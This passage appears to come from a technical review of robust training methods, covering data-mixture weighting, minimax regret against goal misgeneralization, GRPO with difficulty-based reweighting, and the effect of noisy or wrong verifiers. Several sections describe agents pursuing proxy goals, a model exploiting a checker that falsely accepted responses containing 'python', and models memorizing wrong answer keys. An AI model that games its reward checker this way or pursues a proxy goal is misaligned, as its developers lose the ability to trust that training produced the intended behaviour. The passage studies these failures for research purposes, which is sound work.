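Hejna and colleagues also tested the weighting on a dataset in which they had given one part random actions, letting the algorithm divide the weight between this part and the genuine data. When both parts had the same distribution of actions, the random part got 16% of the weight. When the genuine actions were on a smaller scale, their losses were also smaller, and the random part got 94%. The paper refers to the plain objective when describing this test, but the 16% fits the excess loss better. No model can predict random actions, so their plain loss stays high, while their excess loss is close to zero.

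Excess loss doesn't remove every distortion. One small dataset, Toto, made up 3.4% of the data but received 16.3% of the weight, possibly because its actions have an unusual distribution. The resulting policy performed well, but Hejna and colleagues say favoring unusual data isn't necessarily desirable.

### Game levels and unintended goals

When an agent trains in a simulator, its developers choose how often each kind of level appears, and this choice can determine which goal the agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, a mouse that runs to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. In a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse that learned to run to the corner still navigates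 there skilfully. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one.

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels. In all other levels, every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

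The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. In practice, training stops slightly short of the optimum, say within ε of it. If α is at most ε, some policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy goal at deployment but loses more than βC on the true goal. The policy falls within the margin because pursuing the proxy loses no return in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if α and ε are 0.01, C is 0.5 and deployment has only distinguishing levels, a policy that loses 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.5 at deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and training may still find a better one.

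The second theorem concerns minimax regret over all distributions of levels. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible return at deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. The proof assumes that the policy observes which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level. With only partial observations, the bound also includes the regret that no single policy can avoid. Worst-case value offers no such guarantee, because if some maze has no route to the cheese, every policy has a worst-case value of zero and the criterion can't distinguish the corner policy from a good one.

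The experiments used three maze games and compared three ways of choosing levels:

- Domain randomization draws levels from a fixed distribution.
- Prioritized replay also draws from that distribution, but keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly.
- ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps.

When the cheese was usually in the corner, domain randomization produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. The regret-based methods were already robust at 1%. In a second game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, domain randomization needed only about 1% of levels to be distinguishing to avoid the wrong goal.

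To estimate regret, the algorithm can compare the agent's current return in a level with the highest return the agent has achieved there. This worked badly in the third game, where the agent collects keys to open chests. The agent rarely got a high return by chance in the distinguishing levels, which have few chests, so the estimates were too low and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. When the researchers computed the best possible return exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three games for every positive share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

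All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out. If a programming error rewarded the wrong object in a few levels, an agent with the right goal would have high regret there. The same search would then keep selecting those levels and train the agent to pursue the wrong object.

### Difficulty groups for language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and computes a score for each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four responses is right, it gets a score of about 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. Training makes responses with high scores more likely.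 If all four responses are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group prompts by difficulty, whereas TPO allowed for changes in the mix of user groups in preference training. They track how often at least one of eight responses to a prompt is correct and sort the prompts into ten bins by this rate. A prompt changes bins as the model improves, but only after its rate crosses the bin boundary by a margin.

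The algorithm keeps a moving average of the loss in each bin and multiplies the GRPO scores of every prompt in the bin by exp(η × average loss), up to a limit. Because it uses an average rather than a running total, the weights don't build up as they did over the ten updates in the maths example. If the average losses stay at 0.2 and 0.8 and η = 1, the harder bin has 1.8 times the weight of the easier one however long training lasts.

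The loss is an odd measure of difficulty, though. It is the GRPO objective with the sign reversed, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The scores of the responses to one prompt sum to zero, so before an update the loss is just the penalty, whether the prompt is easy or hard.

In practice, most of the weight went to bins of prompts where at least one of eight responses was right 60% to 90% of the time. If the model's attempts are independent, each response is right 11% to 25% of the time, so these prompts are hard for the model but ones it can solve some of the time.

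A second version leaves the weights unchanged and gives some bins more responses per prompt, while keeping the average number the same. According to the underlying theory, the number of responses per prompt should be proportional to the standard deviation of the gradient in that bin.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 maths problems. The next table shows the percentage of test problems that each run's best checkpoint answered correctly in at least one of eight responses.

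| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary GRPO | Reweighted prompts | Reallocated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

In a smaller test on maths problems, reweighting raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%. A version that grouped the problems by class reached 37.7%.

### Checkers that make mistakes

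A group can also look hard because its reference answers are wrong. Whether this matters depends partly on how much false rewards harm training without group weights. The results from 2026 seem to conflict on this.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a simplified model of GRPO. Let J be the share of correct responses that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong response. During training, p changes at the rate

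−η · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and errors by the checker only slow the process down. If J is negative, because the checker accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, p rises towards one. A checker that accepts 80% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones still teaches the right behaviour, while one that accepts 60% and 70% teaches the wrong one. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems showed the same change of direction at J = 0.

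Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found a high tolerance for noise. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python problems and, with a given probability, reversed the test results for all responses to a prompt. The average score stayed within one percentage point of clean training at noise rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The score fell substantially at noise rates of 40% and above. Reversing the results of individual responses did more harm than reversing those of all responses to a prompt together.

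In that experiment, new errors were drawn each time a prompt came up, whereas a wrong answer key gives the same false reward every time. Suppose the right answer is 12 but the key says 15, and the model answers 12 in 60% of its responses, 15 in 20% and something else in the rest. The checker rejects all of the correct responses and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5 for this prompt. If new errors are drawn each time at a rate of 20%, J is 0.6 for every prompt, but if 20% of the keys are wrong, J is 1 for most prompts and zero or negative for the others.

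Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied wrong keys of this kind by replacing correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph problems, got worse once 50% were wrong. On maths, Llama reached nearly the same training reward however many keys were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing answers. When a Llama model was trained further on maths texts and worked reasoning before reinforcement learning, it improved even with 70% of the keys wrong.

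Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the strongest claims of noise tolerance. Shao et al. (2025) had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on clean data. Zhu and Kang rechecked those answers and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form. On three maths benchmarks, a model trained only on the remaining wrong answers scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained on clean data. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

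The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Rahman and colleagues asked whether a model still improves on its starting point, while Zhu and Kang measured how far it falls short of a model trained on clean data. A model can improve and still do worse than one trained on clean data, and part of its improvement may come from learning the answer format.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it makes errors. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a false acceptance that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

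### Group weights on wrong answers

Grouping prompts by difficulty can concentrate training on the prompts where the checker is least reliable. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

The effect of a wrong answer key depends on whether the model ever gives the answer in that key. If it never does, all its responses get zero reward, whatever the group weights. If 15% of its responses give that answer, the prompt is among those that Panaganti, Liang and colleagues' method weighted most heavily. The extra weight then pushes the model harder towards the mistake, so keys made from a model's own frequent errors are the most harmful.

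One group can make training harmful even if the checker is reliable on average. Suppose J is 0.9 for both arithmetic and algebra and −0.3 for the olympiad problems. The average is 0.5 with equal shares, but it becomes negative when the olympiad share exceeds 75%. The ten updates in the first table raised that share to 95%, so group DRO would turn successful training into harmful training if habits learned in one group carried over fully to the others. This calculation is rough because it also assumes that the rewards vary equally in all groups.

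Regret protects against unpredictable answers, but not against consistently wrong ones. With random olympiad answers, the reference model does as badly as the policy, so the excess loss is near zero. If the answer key contains the same mistake throughout, a reference model trained on it can learn the mistake. Suppose its olympiad loss falls to 0.1. The excess losses are then 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. They differ from each other by the same amounts as the plain losses, so the olympiad problems again get 95% of the weight.

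There is little direct evidence on how group weighting behaves when some answers are wrong. The closest is the Re-Mix test with random actions, but random actions are the easy case for excess loss, and the test used imitation rather than rewards. Zhu and Kang tested a related method, dynamic sampling, which skips prompts whose responses all get the same reward. With half of the answers wrong, it did no better than ordinary GRPO, and more than three points worse than GRPO on clean data. Dynamic sampling doesn't give extra weight to the worst group, though, so the result doesn't settle what group DRO would do. In supervised learning, Just Train Twice amplified poisoned images along with the minority group.

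Another approach is to correct the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, estimate how often the checker is wrong and replace each reward R with

(R − a) / (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of wrong responses it accepts and b is the share of correct responses it rejects. On average this equals the true reward. It has to bypass GRPO's standardization, which would cancel the correction, because subtracting a constant and dividing by another leaves standardized scores unchanged. A second correction changes the weights of the updates and needs only b.

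Cai and colleagues report results close to clean training, including in tests where the errors didn't follow their model. Zhu and Kang found no significant benefit from the second correction when the errors depended on the question. A single pair of error rates can't describe a checker that is reliable on arithmetic and misleading on olympiad problems. Separate rates for each group would fit better, but the formula fails for any group where J = 1 − a − b is zero and is unstable when J is near zero.

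A group's loss can be high because the group is hard or because its answers are wrong, so someone has to check the answers. Zhu and Kang did this for 600 database questions, found errors in 372 of them, and obtained 5% to 12% higher accuracy by training on the corrected set. With group DRO, it makes sense to start with the group whose share keeps rising while its loss stays high.
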